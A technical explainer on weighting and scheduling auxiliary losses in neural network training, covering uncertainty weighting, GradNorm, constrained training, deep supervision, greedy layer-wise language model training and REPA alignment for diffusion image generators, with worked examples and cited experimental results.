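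The formula fails when the loss is negative. For example, a designer who wants an activation to line up with a target may minimize their negative cosine similarity. If that loss is −0.8, the objective for σ is −0.4/σ² + log σ, which equals −0.4 at σ = 1 and about −42 at σ = 0.1. This objective has no minimum, so σ shrinks towards zero and the weight grows without limit.

Defining the loss as 1 minus the cosine similarity keeps it from going negative, and at a similarity of 0.8 the weight is 1/(2 × 0.2) = 2.5. Defining it as 2 minus the similarity also keeps it positive and gives exactly the same gradient before weighting, but the weight is then 1/(2 × 1.2) ≈ 0.42. Kirchdorfer and colleagues attribute the problem to cosine similarity having no natural link to any noise distribution, so the theory gives no reason to prefer one version.

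### Does it work, and can it be repaired?

Kendall and colleagues reported that when a network learned depth and a second task together on street scenes, learned loss weights gave a depth error of 0.533 pixels, compared with 0.573 for the best fixed weights. However, every run with fixed weights used the same learning rate and weights that added up to 1. Learned weights can add up to more than 1, which means larger steps under the version of gradient descent used in the paper. Some of the gain could have come from these larger steps.

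In *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning*, Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues (2024) tuned the learning rate separately for each method. On celebrity photographs labeled with 40 attributes, such as baldness, uncertainty weighting had an average error of 9.26%, compared with 9.00% for equal weights. It reached its best validation score after only 6 of 100 passes through the data. Most attributes' training losses dropped almost to zero and a few attributes received most of the weight, much as one would expect from the last row of the table above.

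They also found that σ adapts slowly. When they started it at two different values, the weights took about a quarter of the training run to come together. Their remedy is to skip the learning and compute 1/L afresh for each batch, with a stop-gradient so that the network can't lower its objective through the weight itself. They then pass these inverse losses through a softmax, which makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1:

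weight of loss i = exp(1/(L_i·T)) / Σ_j exp(1/(L_j·T))

A higher temperature T evens out the weights. On the celebrity photographs this version had the lowest error of the methods they compared, 8.95%.

The softmax still gives a smaller weight to a loss that stays high, and it caps each weight but not the ratio between them. With a task loss of 2.5 and an auxiliary loss of 0.01, the auxiliary weight is e^(99.6/T) times the task weight, where T is the temperature. This ratio is 2.7 at T = 100 and about 10⁴³ at T = 1, where the task loss would have almost no effect on training. The best T was 2 or 3 on indoor scenes and 100 on the celebrity photographs, so T must again be tuned to the scale of the losses.

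### GradNorm

Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, set the weights from gradients and from each loss's progress. They object that uncertainty weighting puts no limit on the sum of the weights, so falling losses push up the effective learning rate until training deteriorates. Each step of their method goes as follows:

1. Measure the length of each loss's weighted gradient on the last layer that the losses share, and take the average length.
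2. Divide each loss by its value at the start of training, then by the average of these fractions. A result above 1 means that this loss has fallen less than the others.
3. Raise that result to a power α and multiply it by the average length. This is the target length for the loss's gradient.
4. Nudge the weights so that the actual lengths move towards the targets, then rescale them to add up to the number of losses.

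With two losses and α = 0, GradNorm aims for equal gradient norms. A positive α raises the weight on whichever loss is lagging. If the task loss has halved, the auxiliary loss has not moved and α is 1.5, the target ratio of auxiliary to task gradient norms is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. Uncertainty weighting would have shifted weight toward the task loss instead. Raising the weight on a lagging loss is sensible if that loss is slow to learn. If the auxiliary loss is stuck because the task opposes it, its target keeps rising as the task improves, which will probably reduce the model's capability. GradNorm also divides each loss by its starting value, so the result is undefined when the auxiliary loss is the distance to a frozen copy of the model, which starts at zero.

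On indoor scenes, GradNorm beat equal weights on all three tasks, with a depth error of 0.925 meters against 0.944. Chen and colleagues also tried fixed weights derived from GradNorm, which gave a depth error of 0.939 meters and did slightly better than GradNorm on the other two tasks. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from finding good weights rather than from changing them during training.

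### Stating a limit instead of a weight

A designer may know how low the auxiliary loss has to be without knowing what weight would get it there. Constrained training minimizes the task loss subject to L_aux ≤ ε, where ε is the stated limit. The usual method alternates steps on the combined objective with an update to the weight, now called a multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + ρ·(L_aux − ε))

Here ρ is a small step size. The multiplier rises while the auxiliary loss is above the limit and falls while the loss is below it, but never goes below zero.

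In the one-parameter example with a limit of 4 on θ², suppose λ starts at 0, ρ is 0.01, and θ settles after each update of λ. At first θ is 10 and the auxiliary loss is 100, so λ rises to 0.96. That brings θ down to 5.1 and the auxiliary loss to 26. The next updates raise λ to 1.18 and then 1.35. λ eventually settles at 4, where θ is 2 and the limit is just met. The final λ is the rate at which the task loss would fall as the limit is relaxed, so raising the limit from 4 to 4.1 would lower the task loss by about 0.4. Multiplying the auxiliary loss and its limit by 100 would change the final λ to 0.04 and leave the final θ at 2.

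This solves the problem of scale, but the limit has to be achievable. If no setting of the parameters meets it, λ keeps rising and the task loss increases. The limit also applies to the auxiliary loss and not to the property it stands for, so constrained training, like any other method, can satisfy the loss without producing the property. Where capability matters most, the designer can swap the roles and minimize the auxiliary loss subject to a limit on the task loss. Libon and colleagues did something similar after training, when they set a minimum level of usefulness for choosing among checkpoints.

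### The scalarization debate

The obvious baseline for all these methods is scalarization, which means training on a fixed weighted sum of the losses. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) compared it with five specialized methods in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, including GradNorm and PCGrad, the projection method from the previous section. They trained one network to translate English into both French and Chinese, and varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which has the same effect as varying fixed weights. The results formed a Pareto front, a curve of outcomes on which neither loss can improve without the other getting worse. The results of every specialized method were on that same curve, and in most runs the adaptive weights hardly changed.

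The specialized methods did worse when Romanian replaced Chinese. French had 41 million examples and Romanian only 610,000, and fixed weights near 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best test results in both languages at once.

Xin and colleagues attribute the gains reported in earlier papers to poorly tuned baselines. They simulated researchers who try only three learning rates, each ten times the last. Changing which three were tried moved the results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed. Computing separate gradients also slowed training from about 12 steps a second to 5. At that speed, they could have trained a network four times as deep with fixed loss weights, and the deeper network did better on both languages.

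If the losses are convex, every point on the Pareto front minimizes some weighted sum, so no method can beat well-chosen weights. Neural network losses are not convex, and as Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, a weighted sum misses any stretch where the front bulges away from the origin. Suppose training could reach only three outcomes, with task and auxiliary losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). With weights w and 1 − w, the weighted sum for the third outcome is always 0.6, while the lower of the other two sums is never above 0.5, so no weights select the third. Minimizing the larger of the two losses would select it. The simple multiplier update would swing between the first two outcomes, even though the third has the lowest task loss of those that keep the auxiliary loss at or below 0.6.

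Later experiments mostly support scalarization. In the 2024 benchmark by Kirchdorfer and colleagues, a small network trained on indoor scenes with tuned fixed weights beat separate single-task networks by 5.3% on average. Uncertainty weighting beat them by 0.3%, and equal weights did 4.6% worse. The gap between the best and worst methods shrank from 13 percentage points on the small network to about 3 on larger ones. On street scenes with the largest network, however, tuned fixed weights did worse than uncertainty weighting, and results varied widely between runs.

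The main complaint about grid search is how much computation it takes. With three tasks and steps of 0.1 there are 36 combinations of weights, and a grid over 40 tasks is infeasible. This matters less for a single auxiliary loss, where only λ has to be searched, but the range has to be wide. On street scenes, with two losses, the best weights for the small network were 0.02 and 0.98. The network was 1.9% worse than separate networks with those weights and 59.9% worse with equal weights.

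Researchers can do some of the search for a good weight on a smaller model. Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, found that the ranking of weights was often consistent across sizes of the same architecture. They also found that the choice of weights barely affected how often gradients conflicted.

Gradient lengths may narrow the search further. In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) trained with 19 sets of fixed weights and found that the better sets had more equal gradient lengths. They measure equality as 2r/(1 + r²), where r is the ratio of the gradient norms, so it is 1 at r = 1 and about 0.2 at r = 0.1. But on their street-scene data, GradNorm, which tries to balance the lengths, did slightly worse than equal weights, and the best of 20 searched sets did far better than both. Their performance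 score also counts every task equally, and a designer who cares more about safety than about a small loss of accuracy, or the reverse, has no reason to want r = 1.

All these comparisons used losses on outputs, where a lower loss usually means better performance at something people want. For a loss on activations, a search over λ may find no good value. One activation penalty on a language model, for example, had no effect over a hundredfold range of λ.

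## Deep supervision and layer-by-layer training

Deep supervision attaches extra classifiers to a network's intermediate layers and trains them on the same labels as the output. Each classifier has its own loss, whose gradient flows into the layers below. These auxiliary losses can conflict with the task loss even though they share its labels, because the features useful for immediate classification at a middle layer can differ from those that later layers need for a more accurate classification.

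### Side classifiers as regularizers

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2014), in *Deeply-Supervised Nets*, gave every hidden layer of an image classifier a "companion" loss of the form

α_m · max(0, ℓ_m − γ)

Here ℓ_m is the error of the classifier at layer m plus a penalty on the size of its weights, and α_m sets how much the term counts. Once ℓ_m falls to the threshold γ, the term and its gradient vanish, and only the output loss trains the layer. Lee and colleagues worried that pushing every layer to classify well might hurt the output, but report that it did not. Training error came close to zero with and without the companion losses, but the network trained with them made fewer mistakes on new images.

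They also argue that the losses are compatible. If a middle layer's classifier meets the threshold, the layers above can copy that layer's activation unchanged, and the output can then meet the threshold too. This is true, but it only shows that both losses can be fairly low together. The lowest possible output loss may still require different features in the middle layer.

*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) describes GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network that won that year's ImageNet image classification contest. Its designers trained it with two side classifiers, whose losses each had a weight of 0.3, and removed them after training. They added the classifiers partly because gradients can shrink as they pass back through many layers, and a side classifier gives the lower layers a shorter path. They also hoped the classifiers would regularize the network, meaning constrain it in a way that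 helps it do better on new data.

A follow-up by the Inception team, *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), found little sign of the first benefit. Training curves with and without a side classifier were almost identical until late in training, when the network with the side classifier did slightly better. Removing the lower of the two side classifiers did no harm. The main classifier also did better when the side branch had its own regularization, which was part of why the team concluded that side classifiers act as regularizers.

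That evidence is indirect, and the finding may not extend to older networks. The Inception networks used batch normalization, which rescales activations and makes deep networks easier to train, so side classifiers had fewer training problems to fix. In their retrospective talk *Beyond the Final Layer*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2025) credit deep supervision with regularizing shallower networks and strengthening gradients in deeper ones.

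### What early exits cost the final layer

If designers keep the side classifiers after training, the network can save computation by stopping partway through on easy inputs, which is called early exit. The auxiliary losses then train classifiers that will actually be used, but they may make the final layer's predictions less accurate. *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification* (2017) reported that early classifiers interfere with later ones. Its remedy was to connect each layer directly to many earlier ones, so that later layers can bypass features shaped by an early classifier.

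*Deep Feature Surgery* (2024) calls gradient conflict the major cause of the lost accuracy. A comparison by Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?*, suggests that the order of training matters as well. They trained a small vision transformer with early exits in three ways and measured accuracy with the full computing budget:

| Training | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
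|---|---|---|
| Network first, then exits with the network frozen | 71.6% | 64.0% |
| Network and exits together | 68.4% | 66.5% |
| Network first, then both together | 71.2% | 70.3% |

The first row is the baseline, because its exits cannot affect the network. Training everything together lowered the score by 3.2 points on ImageNet but raised it by 2.5 on CIFAR-100, a much smaller dataset. This is consistent with the extra losses acting as regularizers, which help most when data is scarce.

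The usual reason for freezing the network, given in *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (2025), is that joint training generally makes the final layer worse. But freezing makes the exits less accurate. With a quarter of the computing budget, the frozen ImageNet model was right only 10% of the time, compared with 36% for each of the other two methods.

The last two rows of the table use the same losses, so conflict between the losses cannot by itself explain the difference between the rows. Kubaty and colleagues compared the gradient of each exit with the total gradient. They found that the gradients of the middle exits were closest to the total when everything was trained together from the start, but the last exit's gradient was closest when the network was trained first.

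Language models show a similar trade-off. In *LayerSkip* (2024), all layers share one output head, which turns activations into word probabilities. Applying an exit loss at every layer on every step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate. *LayerSkip* therefore applied the losses in rotation, so that in one run each layer received its exit loss only once every 39 steps. It also gave later layers' losses more weight.

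When they fine-tuned a 24-layer model to turn spoken-style requests into structured commands, the share of exactly correct outputs rose from 0 to 77% at layer 12 and fell by about 3 points at the last layer. Results for Llama 3 8B are harder to interpret. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 66.5 to 60.5, but the model had also trained on 419 billion more tokens (words or word fragments) with some layers randomly skipped, and its last layer had become better at predicting Wikipedia text.

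The most informative LayerSkip experiment used no auxiliary loss. Ordinary training on more text lowered perplexity (the exponential of the prediction loss, which is lower for a better model) at the last layer but raised it sharply at the middle layer. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) likewise found that the middle layers of Pythia, a language model with public checkpoints, became less similar to its final output as training went on. Instruction tuning had a similar effect on another model. So the task loss alone makes middle layers less suited to predicting the output directly, and an exit loss counteracts this.

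Middle layers predict poorly partly because their activations are read through a head fitted to a different layer. *BitSkip* (2025) attributes poor early exits in a model with 85 million parameters to a shared head, though that model had little training data. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Telescopic Language Models*, tested this explanation by refitting only the head. At layer 5 of a 20-layer model trained with losses at only three depths, perplexity fell from 1,412 to 177. Perplexity at that layer was still about six times lower in a model trained to predict from every depth, so the first model's activations were also poorly suited to direct prediction.

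On each step, Zhang and colleagues trained the full model and one randomly chosen depth. The full model reached a perplexity of 14.99, against 13.98 for a model of the same size trained separately. This is a difference of 0.07 nats in the loss (nats are the unit for losses computed with natural logarithms), which they attribute to sharing layers among all the depths. The full-depth loss was necessary on every step, and perplexity was 22.32 when it was included on only about 1.7% of steps. These models had 200 million parameters, and most configurations were run only once.

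### Cutting the gradient between blocks

Greedy local learning goes further and removes the task gradient from the lower layers altogether. It splits the network into K blocks, puts a stop-gradient between each block and the next, and gives every block its own loss. If F_k is block k, h_k its output and sg the stop-gradient, then

h_k = F_k(sg[h_{k−1}])

Each block therefore learns only from the loss directly above it. The practical advantage is that different machines can hold different blocks without waiting for gradients from one another.

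Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, measured what this costs. They trained models of about 125 million and 400 million parameters on educational web text, split into one, two or four blocks of equal depth. With one block, the method is ordinary training. The last block always kept the model's real output head, and all the comparisons use the loss at that head. Each lower block had a temporary head, which was one of three kinds:

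- a small feed-forward network that predicts the next token
- the same network with a transformer layer in front of it
- the transformer version, with the first block also predicting the token after next

Ordinary training gave a loss of 2.771 nats per token for the smaller model and 2.418 for the larger. The table lists how much higher the loss was with isolated blocks.

| Model and blocks | Feed-forward head | Transformer head | Transformer head, two tokens at first block |
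|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, 2 blocks | +0.046 | +0.028 | +0.017 |
| 125M, 4 blocks | +0.132 | +0.078 | +0.074 |
| 400M, 2 blocks | +0.041 | +0.032 | +0.027 |
| 400M, 4 blocks | +0.112 | +0.075 | +0.062 |

A gap of 0.132 nats raises perplexity by about 14%, from 16.0 to 18.2. Every gap more than doubles when the number of blocks increases from two to four. The larger model has smaller gaps with four blocks, but two of its three gaps are larger than the smaller model's with two blocks, so it is unclear whether the gaps would disappear in much larger models.

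Each configuration used a single random seed. Two runs that happened to have identical settings differed by about 0.0025 nats, which Moon and colleagues take as their noise level. One pair gives only a rough estimate of the noise, but the main gaps are at least ten times larger.

The comparison also gives every method the same amount of text, but not the same amount of computation. With four blocks, the temporary transformer heads increase training computation by 78% for the smaller model and 39% for the larger one. In the smaller model, a head takes more computation than the three layers it trains. But the most memory any one machine needs for the larger model falls from 29.2 to about 15.7 gigabytes.

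### Representation myopia

Moon and colleagues also tracked the loss at each of the four blocks, and the four curves nearly coincided. The first block, a quarter of the network, predicted the next token almost as well as the whole stack. A stronger head lowered all four curves but didn't separate them. Moon and colleagues call this pattern representation myopia, meaning that each block learns features that help predict the next token immediately, but few that would help later blocks.

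For example, suppose the first block has room for only one of two features. Feature A helps with the prediction straight away. Feature B is less useful at first, but later layers can combine it with other information.

| Feature kept | Loss at the first block | Loss at the output |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| B | 3.2 | 2.7 |

Ordinary training minimizes only the output loss, so it favors B. With gradient isolation, the first block learns only from its own loss, so it keeps A. The later layers then improve the loss by just 0.1, a small gap similar to the one between the nearly coinciding curves in the experiment.

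As Moon and colleagues acknowledge, nearly coinciding curves don't prove that the lower blocks discarded useful information. The curves are also consistent with an earlier proof by Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) that, for certain restricted classes of functions, layer-by-layer training cannot match joint training, because lower layers correct some of their errors only when they train together with higher ones.

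### What isolation adds to the effect of the loss

Deep supervision sits between these two cases. In the example, if the first block's loss has weight λ and gradients still flow from the output, keeping A costs 2.9 + 3.0λ and keeping B costs 2.7 + 3.2λ. B is better whenever λ is below 1. At GoogLeNet's weight of 0.3, the network would keep B and still have a trained side classifier. With isolation no value of λ leads to B, because the first block never receives the output's gradient. (Stop-gradients can also do the opposite job and shield a language model from an auxiliary loss.)

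The differences in the results table therefore reflect two changes, because Moon and colleagues both added local losses and removed the task gradient from the lower blocks. The study does not include a run with the same temporary heads but no stop-gradients, which would help separate the two effects.

Some older results suggest that isolating layers causes much of the performance loss in layer-by-layer training. Laskin and colleagues (2021), whose experiments Moon and colleagues review, trained a four-layer language model with six million parameters. Its best loss was 3.62 with ordinary training and 3.76 with every layer isolated. The loss was 3.66 when neighboring blocks shared a layer and averaged their two updates to it, which let some influence pass between the blocks even though the training losses were still local.

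An added loss can also hurt performance when gradients flow freely between blocks. Zhang and colleagues' model got worse by 0.07 nats, which is close to the gap for four isolated blocks with transformer heads. The two experiments differ in architecture and in the number of depths trained, so the similar size may be a coincidence. Still, it would be a mistake to treat Moon and colleagues' gaps as the effect of auxiliary losses in general, or to attribute them entirely to the stop-gradients.

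### Predicting two tokens ahead

If local losses make blocks shortsighted, training them to predict further ahead might help. In the two-token version, the first block's head predicts the next two tokens, with equal weight on each. With four blocks, this cut the larger model's gap from 0.075 to 0.062. The smaller model's gap fell only from 0.078 to 0.074, a drop not much larger than the noise.

Training the second and third blocks to predict the second token too raised the gaps to 0.082 for the smaller model and 0.086 for the larger, worse than when every block predicted only one token. In these runs the weight on the second token was 0.75 at the first block, 0.5 at the second and 0.25 at the third. Equal weights at every block did no better for the smaller model, which had a gap of 0.085. This suggests that the 0.75 weight at the first block was not the problem.

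As the weight on the second token fell from block to block, the loss on the next token improved from 3.087 to 2.929 and then 2.858. Later blocks have more layers beneath them, which could explain some of the improvement, though the extra layers helped very little in the one-token runs. Moon and colleagues suggest that predicting the second token preserves general information, which is useful when many layers remain to use it. Close to the output, they suggest, too few layers remain to make up for the less precise next-token prediction. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

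### A contrastive loss solved by position and document identity

Moon and colleagues also tried a local loss on the activations. With a contrastive loss, the head scores one true future activation and many false candidates, and the loss is low when the true one scores high. The idea is that a block can identify its own future activation only by representing what the text is likely to contain. Choosing at random among N candidates gives a loss of log N.

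In the first attempt, all the candidates came from the same sequence of 4,096 tokens, so guessing would give a loss of about 8.3 nats. The loss fell as low as 0.09, but a transformer's activations carry each token's position, which is enough to identify the candidate that comes next. The blocks learned to encode position and kept almost nothing of the text. Loss at the model's output stalled at about 7.25, compared with about 2.9 for local next-token losses, and the team stopped the run early.

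Moon and colleagues then drew the false candidates from the same position in other sequences, so a block that encoded only the position could not get the contrastive loss below about 2.8 nats. They also added the ordinary next-token loss to encourage the first block to keep the content of the text. The contrastive loss still fell to about 0.5. According to Moon and colleagues, the activations now contained enough information about the document to pick out the candidate from the right sequence without predicting anything.

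The contrastive loss could not have shown this, because real prediction would have lowered it too. The evidence against real prediction is the output loss, which was 0.154 nats higher than in ordinary training with the network split into only two blocks. The gap was 0.028 nats for the same split with a transformer head and no contrastive loss, and 0.132 nats even for four blocks with the simplest head.

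The network satisfied the auxiliary loss only superficially, because identifying the position and the document was an easier way to lower the loss than predicting the text. It also lost capability. The experiment was unrelated to safety and gave the model no incentive to hide anything. Moon and colleagues think a contrastive loss might still work if the false candidates ruled out both shortcuts at once, but they did not design such a loss.

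## Aligning an image generator's features with those of another model

Image researchers have had more success than Moon and colleagues with losses on activations, using targets from a second, pretrained network. The best-studied method, REPA (representation alignment), makes image generators learn much faster, but it may hinder their training if applied for too long.

These generators are diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images. In a common version, training mixes a clean image x with random noise ε to get x_t = (1 − t)·x + t·ε, and the network has to predict ε − x. The task loss is the squared error of this prediction. When t is near 1, the input is almost all noise and the network can work out only the rough layout. When t is near 0, only fine details such as texture are missing. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps.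 Researchers grade the results by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far apart generated and real images are in the mean and covariance of their activations in an Inception classifier. A lower FID is better, but a lower task loss does not always come with a lower FID.

### How REPA works

Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Alignment for Generation*, found that diffusion models learn features useful for recognizing objects, but slowly. They probed SiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer with 28 layers and 675 million parameters. Even after 7 million training steps, its features were well behind those of DINOv2 for classifying images. REPA uses DINOv2 as a teacher:

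1. A frozen copy of DINOv2 receives the clean image and outputs a vector y_n for each of N patches.
2. The diffusion model receives the noisy image and computes a hidden state h_n for each patch at a chosen layer, usually the eighth.
3. A small network g, called the projector, converts h_n into a vector of the same size as y_n.
4. The auxiliary loss is the negative average cosine similarity between the two:

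L_REPA = −(1/N)·Σ cos(y_n, g(h_n))

The total loss is L_denoise + λ·L_REPA, usually with λ = 0.5. The projector is trained along with the model and discarded afterwards. Because of the projector, h_n only has to contain enough information for a small network to compute y_n, which is a looser requirement than matching y_n directly.

After 400,000 steps, SiT-XL/2 had an FID of 17.2 without REPA and 7.9 with it. Without REPA, it needed 7 million steps to reach 8.3. The loss weight λ made little difference, with an FID of 8.6 at λ = 0.25 and 7.8 at λ = 1. The choice of layer mattered more. In a 24-layer model, moving the loss from layer 8 to layer 16 raised FID from 10.0 to 12.1, even though linear probe accuracy at the aligned layer rose from 68.1% to 71.1%. Yu, Kwak and colleagues suspect that the layers above the loss must be left unconstrained to model fine detail.

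### Switching the loss off midway

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REPA Works Until It Doesn't*, dropped REPA partway through training SiT-XL/2. Dropping it at step 400K gave a better FID than leaving it on, but dropping it at 100K gave a worse one. To find out why, they measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of the alignment and denoising losses on the eighth block's parameters, using 960 images. They describe the cosine at low noise as positive up to about step 200K, near zero until 400K and negative after that.

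The values they publish are less tidy. They cover five noise levels, from t = 0.02 to t = 0.10:

| Training step | Lowest cosine | Mean | Highest cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100K | 0.006 | 0.034 | 0.069 |
| 200K | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.063 |
| 300K | −0.032 | −0.021 | −0.004 |
| 400K | −0.124 | −0.061 | 0.023 |
| 500K | −0.041 | −0.015 | 0.035 |
| 600K | −0.119 | −0.015 | 0.065 |
| 4M | −0.494 | −0.277 | −0.128 |

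The early cosines are positive but tiny, and they are still mixed in sign at 600K steps. Only the last row shows clear conflict, and there are no measurements between 600K and 4 million steps.

The HASTE method combines REPA with a second auxiliary loss and drops both at a fixed training step, 250K for SiT-XL/2. The second loss trains the model's attention maps, which determine how much each patch draws on every other patch, to match DINOv2's. HASTE reached an FID of 8.39 after 50 epochs (passes through the data), compared with 8.61 for the plain model after 1,400. After 100 epochs it reached 5.31, compared with 5.90 for REPA after 800.

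The first of these comparisons has nothing to do with stopping, because 50 epochs is 250K steps, the moment when the losses go off. The second mixes the effect of stopping with that of the attention loss. An ablation, which adds or removes one component at a time, helps to separate them. These are the FIDs after 100 epochs:

| Auxiliary losses on SiT-XL/2 | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 14.8 |
| REPA | 7.5 |
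| Attention | 8.5 |
| REPA and attention | 8.1 |
| REPA and attention, both dropped after 50 epochs | 5.3 |

By this point, keeping the attention loss on does slight harm, and the whole gain comes from stopping. But the size of that gain is doubtful. At 400K steps, the run that kept both losses had a better FID than the stopped run, 5.5 against 7.3. Over the next 100K steps, its FID worsened to 8.1, while the stopped run's improved to 5.3. A third run dropped the losses at 400K and also got worse, ending at 7.4, which keeping the losses on can't explain. With swings this large, the result depends heavily on when one compares the runs.

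Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *What Visual Generators Need from Teachers*, leaving out the attention loss and using an improved form of REPA on SiT-B/2, a model with 12 layers and 130 million parameters. Stopping the alignment loss at 250K steps lowered the FID at 400K from 20.40 to 18.83 with the loss at layer 4, and from 20.86 to 19.32 with the loss at layer 6. They ran each configuration once. When they repeated some shorter runs with a new random seed, FID changed by at most 0.58, and they treat gaps above about 1.5 as reliable. The two gains, 1.57 and 1.54, are only slightly above that threshold.

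HASTE's advantage over REPA may be small for the largest model. In *Where Should a Diffusion Transformer Meet Its Teacher?*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained SiT-XL/2 for 400K steps and got an FID of 7.29 with HASTE and 7.79 with REPA. With classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique that pushes each image towards the requested class, REPA did better, scoring 2.91 to HASTE's 3.06.

Leaving REPA on also does much less damage than the title *REPA Works Until It Doesn't* suggests. In the original experiments, which never switched it off, FID continued to fall, from 7.9 at 400K steps to 6.4 at 1 million and 5.9 at 4 million. All of these are better than the plain model (λ = 0) at 7 million steps, so REPA did not reduce capability relative to training without it, though a better schedule might bring further improvement. REPA can reduce capability in other domains, however. *Self-Supervised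 Flow Matching for Scalable Multi-Modal Synthesis* (2026) reports that it made audio generation worse than training without it.

### Does the student outgrow the teacher?

Wang, Zhao and colleagues attribute the turning point to a mismatch in capacity. DINOv2 learned to recognize what is in a picture, and its features leave out much of the fine detail. A generator has to produce that detail too, so matching DINOv2 eventually constrains it. To support this explanation, they gave DINOv2 blurred images and trained a student to match the resulting features. Over the first 200K steps, FID improved almost as much as with sharp images, so the early benefit comes from coarse structure.

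They also make the stronger claim that the student's own capacity overtakes the teacher's. The evidence on what students learn is against this, at least for the kind of information DINOv2 encodes. Yu, Kwak and colleagues found that the plain model had not caught up after 7 million steps. Wang, Chen and colleagues isolated the part of each DINOv2 layer that the layer below could not linearly predict, and tried to recover it from the hidden states of a SiT-B/2 trained without alignment. After 400K training steps, they could recover about 20% of the variance for layer 3 but less than 5% for layers 9 and 12. The student still had a lot to learn from the teacher, yet stopping alignment helped a model of the same size.

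The changes in the features after the loss stopped support the weaker claim. In the run with the loss at layer 6, alignment had reduced the share of DINOv2's last-layer information that the student lacked from 0.92 to 0.44 by step 200K. The loss stopped at 250K, and by 400K the missing share had risen to 0.64. The student lost some of what it had learned from DINOv2 but still made better images than the run that kept the loss. This would be expected if the activations have limited room for both the teacher's features and fine detail.

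Some evidence from robotics supports the stronger claim. *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure* (2026) aligned four robot-control models with DINOv2 and scored the features of all five models by how well they group situations that call for similar movements. The two robot-control models that scored below DINOv2 improved, and the two that scored above it got worse. However, this compares different models rather than one model at different points in its training.

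*What Matters for Representation Alignment* (Singh, Leng and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 vision encoders as teachers and found that a teacher's spatial structure predicted the student's FID much better than its accuracy at classifying images. Measures of spatial structure, such as whether nearby patches have more similar features than distant ones, had correlations with FID of about 0.85 or more in absolute value, compared with 0.26 for accuracy. Yu, Kwak and colleagues had thought that encoders with better recognition features make better teachers. But one teacher that classified 82.8% of images correctly gave an FID of 32.3, while a smaller one with better spatial structure classified 53.1% correctly and gave a better FID of 21.0. REPA still worked better than no alignment with SIFT or HOG, hand-designed image descriptors from 1999 and 2005, as the teacher.

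SIFT features don't encode more about objects than a large diffusion model does, so if aligning with them helps, the benefit probably comes from learning early which parts of an image belong together. The result with blurred images also fits this explanation. The diffusion model might then stop benefiting from spatial structure long before its features surpass the teacher's. But the FIDs for those two encoders come from step 100K, so they can't show whether spatial structure stops being useful later.

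*Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026), a survey, accepts the capacity explanation and adds that the conflict is stronger in models that work on raw pixels instead of compressed images. One such model, *PixelDiT* (2025), still benefited greatly from REPA at 160 epochs, with an FID of 1.97 compared with 4.33 without it. The benefit had shrunk since epoch 80, when the scores were 2.36 and 6.58, but these results don't show that the loss had become harmful.

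### How much a negative cosine proves

The measured cosines are too small to show on their own whether adding the REPA gradient makes a training step raise the denoising loss. By the condition derived earlier, a joint step lowers that loss if 1 + r·cos φ is positive, where r is the norm of the weighted REPA gradient divided by the norm of the denoising gradient. At step 400K the mean cosine was −0.061, so r would have to exceed 16 for a joint step to raise the denoising loss. At 4 million steps it would have to exceed 3.6. Wang, Zhao and colleagues don't report r. If it were 1, the conflict at 400K would slow the fall in the denoising loss by about 6%.

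The same arithmetic does not explain why REPA helps. A cosine of 0.05 with r = 1 would speed up the fall in loss by only 5%, but REPA reached the plain model's FID in less than a seventeenth of the steps. Most of the benefit must build up over many steps as later layers learn to use the better features, which a cosine taken at a single step does not measure.

A falling cosine is also normal when two losses have different minima. In the earlier example, the task loss was (θ − 10)² and the auxiliary loss was θ². Suppose training starts at θ = 20 with λ = 1. Both gradients push θ down at first, so the cosine is 1 until θ passes 10, and −1 from then until training settles at 5. Dropping the auxiliary loss at that point would help the task, even though neither loss has changed and the example involves no difference in capacity. The falling cosine therefore fits the capacity explanation, but it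 fits the much more general explanation of different minima equally well.

HASTE's own combined loss shows how unreliable the sign can be. At 200K steps, its cosine with denoising was negative at all four noise levels up to t = 0.1. The run's FID was then 9.9, against 24.3 without auxiliary losses, and it fell to 8.4 over the next 50K steps. At 290K steps, past HASTE's normal stopping point, the cosine was positive at six of seven noise levels. A rule that dropped the auxiliary losses at the first negative value would have done so far too early.

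Two later studies disagree about what the cosine between the alignment and denoising gradients predicts. Wang, Chen and colleagues ran 14 short experiments that aligned different DINOv2 layers with different student layers. Experiments with higher cosines generally benefited less from alignment, with rank correlations of −0.91 at step 10K, −0.93 at 30K and −0.49 at 50K. They argue that the gradients agree most where denoising is already teaching the student the same thing, so alignment has little to add. The denoising loss at the end of these runs also had almost no relation to the improvement in FID.

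Hu and colleagues found the opposite. They took a small model trained without alignment, added REPA at layer 2, 9 or 12, and trained it for another 25K steps. Starting from step 100K, layer 12 gave the best FID and layer 2 the worst. Starting from 200K, the order reversed. The mean cosine predicted the order both times, though the test covered only three layers at two points in training. The two studies may be compatible, because Hu and colleagues varied the student layer but kept the target fixed, whereas Wang, Chen and colleagues also changed the target. A target that the student has nearly learned can have a high cosine but be of little use.

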